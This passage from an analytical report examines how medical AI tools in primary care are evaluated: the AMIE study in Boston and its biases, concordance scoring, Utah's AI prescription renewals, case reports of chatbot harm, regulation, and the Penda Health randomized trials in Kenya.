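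The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the patients, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a conversation with AMIE, 100 finished one and 98 went on to see the doctor. After the first 50 conversations, the researchers had to switch AMIE from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow, so the results mix two models.

The researchers accepted only patients who had one main complaint and whom the clinic's staff had already judged not to need emergency care. They excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their main language, or had no laptop or desktop computer. Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

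A GP can't apply such exclusions, and often can't tell in advance whom they would exclude. Depression is common among tired patients, but few of them book an appointment for it. The Boston study didn't identify two such patients in advance either. They had to leave the study during their conversation with AMIE, one because of pregnancy and one because of a mental health problem. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the chart was not what the patient wanted to discuss. One of the two patients who finished with AMIE but never saw the doctor had recovered by the day of the appointment. The analysis left that patient out, although patients who get better by themselves make up much of a GP's work.

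### How the researchers set the final diagnosis

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists (specialists in adult medicine) read the patient's chart, including any later test results, scans and specialists' notes. They chose the most reasonable final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Two of them then counted AMIE's list as a match if it contained that diagnosis or something very close to it.

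| Diagnoses counted from the top of AMIE's list | Patients whose final diagnosis was among them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 of 98 (56%) |
| 3 | 73 of 98 (75%) |
| 5 | 83 of 98 (85%) |
| 7 | 88 of 98 (90%) |
| 10 | 88 of 98 (90%) |

The 90% figure therefore depends on a list of seven. Eight of those 88 matches were close rather than exact. With only 98 patients, the 95% uncertainty range around 90% is about 84% to 96%.

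Diagnostic tests had confirmed 46 of the 98 final diagnoses (47%). A specialist had helped to establish another 17 without a test, and the remaining 35 were the clinic doctor's own judgment. The share confirmed by tests is much larger than the 18% of VAMPIRE patients who had a physical diagnosis after a year, but the Boston clinic also saw patients with recognisable problems, which VAMPIRE did not include.

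AMIE's accuracy was higher for the 52 diagnoses without a test than for the 46 with one, although the difference could be due to chance. The untested patients may have had simpler illnesses. The doctors may also have taken some of those diagnoses from AMIE's list, which they could see before they saw the patient.

This is incorporation bias, and hiding AMIE's output from the three internists could not remove it, because they read notes written by doctors who had received that output. The doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. They had read AMIE's transcript or summary before 44 of these visits and had no chance to read either before the other 16. In 25 of the 44, the doctor thought AMIE's conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. Even a doctor who had read neither could hear AMIE's suggestions from the patient, who had seen them on the screen.

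The study can't show how much this raised the score. Suppose that in ten of the 52 untested cases the doctor would otherwise have settled on a condition that was not on AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy would then have been 78 out of 98, or 80%, even though its lists were the same. Tests reduce this bias somewhat, since a blood result doesn't depend on who suggested the test. But doctors order tests for the conditions they have in mind, so a disease that neither AMIE nor the doctor considered would probably have gone untested. To measure AMIE's accuracy independently, the researchers would have had to keep its list from both the doctor and the patient until the doctor had recorded a diagnosis, and then the list couldn't have prepared them for the visit.

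### Blinded ratings against the clinic's doctors

The chart diagnosis was not a fair standard for comparing the accuracy of AMIE and the doctors. In 35 cases it rested on the clinic doctor's judgment alone, so the doctor would have been right by definition. The researchers therefore asked eight internists to rate the lists of diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the doctors without telling them which were which. Three internists rated each case, and the researchers used the median rating.

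The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe. They rated the doctors' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE may have suggested more tests because it had less information. It could not examine patients, hear their tone of voice or open their medical records. The doctors could do all of this, and in many cases they also had the history AMIE had taken, so the raters were often comparing AMIE alone with doctors it had helped.

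Finding no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in 98 patients doesn't show that they were equally good, particularly at avoiding rare, dangerous mistakes. The raters also didn't always compare full lists of diagnoses. AMIE usually listed more conditions than the doctor, so to blind the raters, the researchers cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one. This often removed the lower part of AMIE's list, which had raised its accuracy from 75% to 90%.

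A language model also rewrote the plans and lists in a standard format to disguise who had produced them. Doctors checked a sample of the rewritten outputs and found one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes in 30 from AMIE, and none in 30 from the clinic's doctors. Raters guessed who had produced the work in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. Any bias for or against AI could therefore have affected their marks.

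The same internists rated AMIE's conversations highly and marked its medication history as inadequate in only one case, but they had just the transcript to judge by. If a patient like the tired woman had answered "no" to a question about medication, the transcript would have looked complete.

### What zero safety stops can show

The supervising physicians had instructions to interrupt a conversation if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed by it or asked to stop, or if the physicians saw a risk of clinical harm. They did not stop any of the 100 completed conversations. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such stops is 3/100, or 3%. The true rate could still be one in 40 conversations, which would be a lot for a busy clinic.

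The study gives no upper limit for the rate at which AMIE undertriages emergencies, the cases that matter most. Staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and none of the participants went on to emergency care, so *n* is zero and 3/*n* is undefined. AMIE's developers had trained it to recommend emergency care when necessary, but the researchers acknowledge that its ability to do so with real patients remains unstudied.

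A supervisor could also correct AMIE without stopping it. The preprint describes three such remarks to patients. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care (safety-netting). The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. None of these remarks counted as a safety stop, although at least two concerned tasks that must be done well for waiting to be safe.

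*The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in October 2026, with the same main figures but a different number of corrections. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) gives the same 98 patients and the same 90%, with doctors still ahead on cost and practicality. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations and noted one made-up statement. Yesil calls the additions frequent, which is a strong word for six conversations out of 98, but with so few patients, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%.

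These corrections make the study's safety record harder to interpret. A physician checked AMIE's advice, so the results leave out any harm the physician prevented. Supervisors could correct only what they recognised as wrong at the time. If AMIE had reassured a patient with an early cancer, the conversation might have looked just like one in which the reassurance was justified. Patients also knew that a physician was watching and may have behaved differently from people alone with a chatbot at home.

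Live supervision of every conversation would be too expensive for routine use. Having a doctor step in only when the system is unsure would cost less, but it would have missed many of AMIE's errors. The researchers logged the probabilities AMIE gave to its diagnoses after each exchange, and its confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not its first diagnosis was right. Further questions improved its list of diagnoses in successful conversations, but in the others the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start.

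Most of the doctors who had read AMIE's output liked it. They found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits and somewhat harmful in one. Patients' attitudes to AI also improved after they talked to AMIE, although fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy. Google announced the *Lancet* publication in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), a post by one of the study's leaders. The evidence for better relationships comes largely from interviews with 20 patients and ten doctors. The study had no comparison group of patients who saw the doctor without talking to AMIE first, and Google's parent company paid for it.

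### Scoring AI by agreement with the treating doctor

Other researchers have used a service's existing records to compare what the AI recommended with what the doctor then did. This provides far more cases than live supervision, but it makes the doctor's decision the reference standard.

K Health, an American company, supplies software that questions patients before they see a doctor online. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, the software combines several machine-learning models with written rules, so it works differently from AMIE. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in virtual primary care* (2023), Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues examined 102,059 online consultations. The doctors chose a diagnosis from the software's list in 84% of cases and its top suggestion in 61%. However, they could see the list when they chose,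 so it may have influenced them.

*Comparison of initial artificial intelligence (AI) and final physician recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to an online service run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. The patients had respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The software's recommendations on diagnosis and treatment agreed with the doctor's final ones in 57% of visits. If the study had measured only agreement, it would have scored the software at 57% and, in effect, the doctors at 100%.

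Physician reviewers graded the software's and the doctors' recommendations in every visit where the two differed, and in a sample of those where they agreed. The grades were optimal, reasonable, inadequate and potentially harmful. After adjusting for the sampling, the researchers estimated that the software's recommendations were optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' in 67%. The software's were better in 21% of visits, the doctors' were better in 11%, and the two were equally good in 68%.

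The software and the doctor disagreed in 43% of visits. If the reviewers always gave equal grades when the two agreed, then they preferred the software in about half of the disagreements, preferred the doctor in about a quarter, and rated the two equally in the rest. On that assumption, the reviewers considered the software's recommendation no worse than the doctor's in most of the disagreements, all of which a concordance score would have counted as the software's errors.

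That doesn't prove the software was better than the doctors. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software, and K Health funded the study. The reviewers also worked from records, so they could have given a good decision a lower grade if the doctor departed from a guideline because of something the patient said on the call but didn't write it down. The software offered recommendations only when its confidence was high enough, which removed some of the hardest cases, and the five groups of symptoms do not include tiredness or dizziness. The researchers also didn't know whether the doctors had looked at the software's recommendations before deciding.

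Doctronic, another American company, offers patients a consultation with an AI system and then an optional online consultation with a doctor. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the system with doctors in 500 consecutive urgent care cases. The top diagnoses matched in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they preferred the system's diagnosis in 36% and the doctor's in 9%, and thought the two equally good in the rest. The researchers worked for or with the company.

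The system and the doctor agree on plans more easily than on diagnoses because similar illnesses often call for the same care. The results for Doctorina, a different system, also suggested this. If the system diagnoses acute bronchitis and the doctor diagnoses a cold, both may recommend rest, fluids and a return visit if the cough lasts more than three weeks.

Comparing plans also leaves more room for lenient marking. Two plans can count as compatible because both include a painkiller and a follow-up visit, even if the visit is in two days in one and two weeks in the other. For the tired woman, a plan of "blood tests and review" would match her GP's whether or not it included advice to return at once if she lost weight.

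Agreement of 99.2% means that only four plans in 500 differed, but a high score is easy to reach when few patients are seriously ill. Judging the system's safety would require knowing how many patients needed urgent care and what the system advised for them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the state of Utah and Doctronic announced a programme in which the company's AI could renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Utah's office for AI policy can relax state rules for companies while they test products under agreed conditions. The programme covered about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions but excluded controlled drugs such as opioids. The AI asks the patient questions before it renews a prescription, and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI renewed that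 class on its own.

A prescription renewal is easier to check than a new complaint because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so a reviewer mainly has to ask whether anything has changed. But renewing is right for most patients, so an AI that always renewed would agree with its reviewers most of the time. An AI's safety therefore depends on whether it identifies the few patients who should not continue, such as someone whose kidneys have become too weak for the usual dose.

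This kind of monitoring has an advantage over most evidence from AI in public use, because the state can learn how many renewals took place as well as how many went wrong. But 250 renewals are too few to rule out rare harm. If physicians found no harmful renewal among the first 250 in a class, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of harmful renewals at 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously harmful, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none. The limit falls as renewals accumulate, provided somebody keeps checking a sample of them.

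The reviewers' verdicts are also a process measure, since they show whether a physician would have renewed the prescription from the information the AI collected. If a patient forgot to mention dizziness, the AI would renew the prescription, and a physician reading the same answers very likely would too. To find out whether such patients come to harm, the state would need to follow them through pharmacies, clinics and hospitals, and compare them with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. If the AI's confidence is as unreliable as AMIE's, passing uncertain cases to a doctor will not catch the cases in which the AI is confident but wrong.

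### Reports of harm

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do so outside any such programme, and researchers learn about harm to them largely from individual reports. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a man of 60 who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, a toxic compound, for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never obtained his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked it a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide but gave no specific health warning.

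Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) report a case closer to general practice in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*. A man had temporary double vision after a heart procedure and asked ChatGPT about it instead of seeking care at once. The cause was a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke.

Such reports can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show how it came about, but they can't show how common it is. Suppose doctors publish or file 40 reports of harm from one chatbot and ten from another, but people had 20 million health conversations with the first and only one million with the second. The second chatbot has fewer reports but a higher rate, ten per million conversations compared with two. The companies know roughly how many conversations take place, but a doctor who writes up one patient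 doesn't. Even with that number, one could calculate only the rate of reported harm. If doctors reported one in 100 harms from the first chatbot and one in ten from the second, the first would cause harm at twice the rate of the second.

Doctors are also more likely to write up unusual cases, such as bromide poisoning, than common ones, such as a cancer found four months late. Bromide poisoning is now rare enough to be worth publishing, and a laboratory can measure its cause.

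Suppose 10,000 women ask a chatbot about new tiredness. If they resemble the patients White and colleagues followed, about 142 will be diagnosed with cancer within a year. Suppose the chatbot wrongly reassures ten of those 142, who then put off seeing a doctor. When their cancers are diagnosed, those ten look like the other 132. Hospital staff have no reason to ask about a chatbot conversation months earlier, and the patient may have forgotten it, deleted it or never connected it with the delay. Some of the cancers would also have been found no earlier if she had gone to her GP instead. Only a comparison with similar women who did not use the chatbot could reveal the extra delays.

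Errors are just as hard to trace when the doctor uses the AI. If a GP accepts a wrong suggestion and signs the note, a reviewer who later finds the mistake will attribute it to the GP. If an AI scribe omits a patient's mention of blood in the urine, the note will still look complete. Unless the practice has kept both the recording and the AI's output, nobody can establish who or what made the error.

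Regulators' formal reporting systems have the same weaknesses. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE and warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a problem occurs. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports on about 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing their safety.

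In the UK, doctors and patients can report problems with medical devices, including software, through the Yellow Card scheme of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. These rules apply to medical devices, so they may not cover a chatbot that a company sells for general use without making medical claims, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

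### What regulators ask for before and after release

A company's duty to give a regulator evidence depends first on what it says the product is for. A 2016 US law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that gives a diagnosis directly to patients does not qualify. A tool can therefore reach GPs without the FDA review it would need if it were offered to patients.

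In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, for AI products that do count as devices. The FDA asks companies to test on data kept separate from training, report results for relevant groups of patients, and explain how users will work with the output. It also asks how the company established its reference standard and how uncertain that standard is. If clinicians supplied the answers, the company should describe who they were, how they resolved disagreements and how much their judgments varied. A company that followed this advice would disclose much of what the Boston study reports about its chart diagnoses. The FDA also encourages plans for monitoring performance after release, since a model can become less accurate when its patient population changes or doctors use it differently.

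In Britain, the MHRA regulates software that counts as a medical device, and the manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation. The amount of outside scrutiny that evaluation gets depends on the product's risk class, and manufacturers have been able to self-certify some software in the lowest class. Health service standards also require a safety case, in which the manufacturer lists the ways the product could harm patients and what it has done about each. The organisation using the product must do the same for its own setting. This makes a company think about undertriage in advance, but it does not measure how often undertriage or any other hazard occurs.

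The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use, comes closest to asking whether patients benefit. Under its evidence standards for digital products, those that diagnose or guide treatment need the most evidence. Their makers should show that the product is effective, that its benefits appear in real use, and that they have a plan to track its performance over time. Neither NICE's standards nor the FDA's guidance generally requires a randomized trial, so a company can often meet them with studies of accuracy or agreement with doctors.

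## Randomized trials that follow patients

Many patients recover whatever their doctor does, so only a randomized comparison can show whether an AI tool helps them. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has twice compared clinicians with and without one such tool.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's work. Each time the officer completes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, the tool processes everything entered so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice the officer can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning the officer must acknowledge but need not act on.

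AI Consult reads only what the officer types, so it would not have known about the tired woman's hay fever tablet either.

### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first comparison. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. The researchers asked 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Two OpenAI models also rated the notes using the same instructions.

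| Type of error | Reduction according to physicians | Reduction according to GPT-4.1 | Reduction according to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The reductions were larger in the models' assessments than in the physicians', particularly for history and treatment. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because one OpenAI model checked the notes of the officers with the tool as they wrote, which could have led them to write notes that suited other models too.

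The physicians' ratings were not very consistent. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa for whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error. Since the physicians did not know which officers had the tool, random disagreement should have made the difference between the groups harder to detect rather than created one. The length of the notes is a bigger concern, because a physician may rate a fuller history more highly even if both officers asked the same questions. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

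The researchers calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

Most patients recovered with or without the tool. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.23), and about 60% of patients had no recorded answer.

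Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. When the physicians thought an officer had prescribed an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% of patients went elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. Patients who wanted an antibiotic may have been satisfied once they got one. Rewarding a model for keeping patients from going elsewhere could train it to overprescribe.

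OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The 2026 trial of 9,691 patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed around patients' outcomes. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and the researchers enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in, and lost touch with only 90.

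The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. For rare events, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The interval runs from 45% fewer to 8% more.

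Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That estimate is adjusted, and in the raw counts the group with the tool had eight more failures than the group without it.

An adjusted result can point the opposite way from the raw one if the two groups attended different clinics. The following figures are invented.

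| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic. But it looks harmful when the clinics' results are combined, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox, because most patients seen with the tool attended the clinic where failures are more common.

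The real trial had a similar imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. In the 2025 study, Penda had split the officers evenly within each clinic, which limits this problem. Agweyu and colleagues say that the statistician assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but do not mention balancing the groups by clinic.

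The adjustment also accounts for differences between officers. If one officer with the tool had unusually many failures, the statistical model would attribute part of the excess to that officer rather than to the tool.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it comes closer to comparing similar groups. But it is based on only 196 failures among the patients of 103 officers, fewer than two per officer, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because their method pulls the estimate for a clinic with few failures towards the overall result.

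The result is somewhat less certain because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. If half of the missing patients had a treatment failure, that would add about 16 more failures to the group with the tool than to the other, twice the original gap of eight.

### What counted as a treatment failure

Treatment failure included returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and having a safety event. Safety events ranged from death to a delayed referral, an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis.

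Establishing that a patient died is easy, but deciding whether a prescription was inappropriate takes judgment, so a panel of six Kenyan family physicians adjudicated the reported events. Two members separately reviewed a summary of each event and decided whether it met the definition and whether it was related to the original complaint. If they still disagreed after discussion, a third member decided. The panel did not know which officers had the tool and did not see its advice, which protected the result from incorporation bias. Still, part of this outcome measure was a judgment about the officer's decisions, much like a process measure.

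The panel could also judge only events that came to light. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose after the trial had ended. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his high heart rate. Njeri listened to his chest and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Without the alert, Njeri says, the child would have gone home. If an officer in the trial had missed such a defect and the child's cold had cleared up within 14 days, the researchers would probably have recorded no treatment failure.

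Return visits are also hard to interpret. Good safety-netting brings patients back, but a patient who returns with unresolved symptoms counts as a treatment failure. In the 2025 study, the physicians less often found patient education and a follow-up plan missing when the officer had the tool. If officers with the tool told more patients when to return, this better care could have raised the number of failures counted.

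### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the tool clearly improved these ratings. The adjusted odds ratio for a better rating was 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) for the recorded diagnosis and 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) for the treatment plan. Because good ratings are common, these odds ratios overstate the risk ratios. If half the diagnoses recorded without the tool earned a "good" rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that share to about 64%, whereas a risk ratio of 1.74 would raise it to 87%.

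Agweyu and colleagues found better process, in Donabedian's terms, but no clear improvement in outcome. This may be because the notes improved more than the care. Officers could copy parts of AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a treatment plan could include follow-up advice that the patient never heard.

The trial's records of specific decisions give this explanation some support. Among 315 patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. Their decision about whether to prescribe antibiotics was correct in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. With so few patients, both differences could be due to chance. Across the whole trial, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost, so some prescriptions probably changed. The researchers had not planned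 that spending analysis.

The follow-up may also have been too short to show a benefit. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses end within two weeks whatever the officer does. Finding high blood pressure or diabetes could prevent harm years later, but officers with the tool did not find more of either. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without the tool, and the two groups had 32 and 33 patients with diagnosed diabetes. Longer follow-up would therefore be unlikely to reveal a benefit from diagnosing those two conditions, but it might reveal one from rarer diagnoses such as the boy's heart defect.

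Agweyu and colleagues also point out that care at Penda was already good. The company audits its clinics regularly, and Korom and colleagues report that an earlier rule-based system and other improvements had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Yet the physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Patients' short-term outcomes had much less room to improve, since 98% of those seen without the tool had no treatment failure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* includes a caution that the findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

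Some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same clinics. During that study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid common mistakes. If the statistician assigned officers without regard to the earlier study, about half of the new comparison group would have just spent 11 weeks using the tool. Any lasting improvement in their work would make the tool's effect look smaller.

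### The review of 1,000 red alerts

Another possible explanation is that officers ignored good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. It was neutral about 40 and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 it rated plainly unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

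The panel thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases. It therefore faulted the officer in at least 521 of the 805 cases in which the officer did not fully follow the advice.

Penda's experience in 2025 suggests that officers can be persuaded to take more notice of alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then coached the officers who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% among those officers and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, before the coaching, to 13% afterwards. In the 2026 trial, the researchers added no incentives or enforcement because they wanted to test the tool as clinics would ordinarily use it.

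A trial could test how much this matters by randomly assigning some officers to receive coaching along with the tool. This would be fairer than comparing patients whose officers followed the alerts with patients whose officers ignored them, which would not settle the question because officers may ignore alerts mainly when the patient looks well.

The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often AI Consult failed to warn an officer about a serious mistake. The 2025 study gives some idea, because the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits in which the tool's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red.

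Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, and the company's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases, the tool failed to suggest anything safer, including one in which an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In a different case, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool produced several red alerts. The officer may never have seen them, because red alerts did not always appear in the first weeks.

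In the 2026 trial, reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. With no such harm among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 6 per 10,000 on its rate, but only if the reviewers recognised every case in which the tool contributed. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

### How many patients a trial needs

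The number of patients required in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the risk without the tool and *p*₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the tool halves treatment failures from 2% to 1%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300. The number rises steeply as the effect shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

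| Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 73,000 |

These figures assume that each patient's result is independent of the others. In the Kenyan trial, each officer saw about 90 of the patients, and patients who share an officer tend to have more similar results. Ninety patients of one officer therefore provide less information than 90 patients who each saw a different officer. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied the number of patients needed by 1.5, and they also allowed for losing 10% of patients. On those assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 7,700 patients in total, and they aimed for 9,000. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would take about 244,000, about 25 times as many as they enrolled.

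Treatment failures occurred in 2.0% of the comparison group, matching the 2% assumed in the sample-size calculation, although Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated. The more serious problem was that they planned for a tool that would halve failures, which the trial's interval of 0.55 to 1.08 makes unlikely.

The 2025 results suggest that a halving was too much to expect. The physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented dangerous and trivial errors equally well, failures would also fall by 13%, from 2% to about 1.74%. A trial would need more than 40,000 patients in each group to detect that difference, even before allowing for clustering. If some failures have other causes, such as an illness that gets worse despite the right treatment, the reduction would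 be smaller. The tool could reduce failures by more than 13% only if it was particularly good at preventing dangerous errors, which is the purpose of the red alerts.

Hospital admissions and deaths are less open to interpretation than treatment failure, but even rarer. In the trial, 14 patients seen with the tool and 17 of the others were admitted or died. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in that risk would take about 60,000 patients in each group, before accounting for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial of rare events like these would need more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

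The researchers leave open what the main outcome of such a trial should be. An outcome tied to one disease would miss most of what a general-purpose tool does in primary care, while an outcome such as death often requires more patients than a trial can enrol.

The problem is much smaller when patients already have a serious diagnosis. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, includes an American study of decision support for 6,848 patients with pneumonia. The odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with the support. As an illustration, if 8% of such patients would otherwise die, a trial would need about 2,500 patients per group to detect a fall of a quarter, to 6%. Detecting the same proportional fall from 2% would take 10,800 per group. Researchers can also count deaths without a panel to judge each case.

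### Other trials and reviews

Two other randomized trials published in 2026 tested chatbots built on language models. Tao and colleagues studied one meant to ease the move from primary care to a specialist (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Li and colleagues (not the GPBench team) studied one designed with the community it serves (*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*). Agweyu and colleagues cite both as evidence from other settings. Neither trial can confirm or contradict the Kenyan result, because a chatbot does a different job from a tool that checks a clinician's notes.

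Older kinds of AI show a similar gap between process and outcomes. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) searched for studies published through 2025 in which clinicians used AI with real patients in primary or ambulatory care, and found ten. The systems studied included image classifiers and risk scores built from medical records.

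The clearest success was a 22,641-patient trial of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians with the software newly diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for clinicians without it. This effect is much easier to establish than a reduction in treatment failures, because the software looks for one condition and a heart ultrasound can confirm it. Jain and colleagues note that this increase in detection does not demonstrate a benefit to patients.

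Another trial tested an algorithm that searches medical records for signs of dementia. The algorithm alone did not increase diagnoses, with 10.3% of patients newly diagnosed compared with 12.4% under usual care. In clinics that also gave patients a questionnaire, 15.4% were newly diagnosed. The questionnaire may have supplied information that the records lacked, although the trial had no group that used the questionnaire alone.

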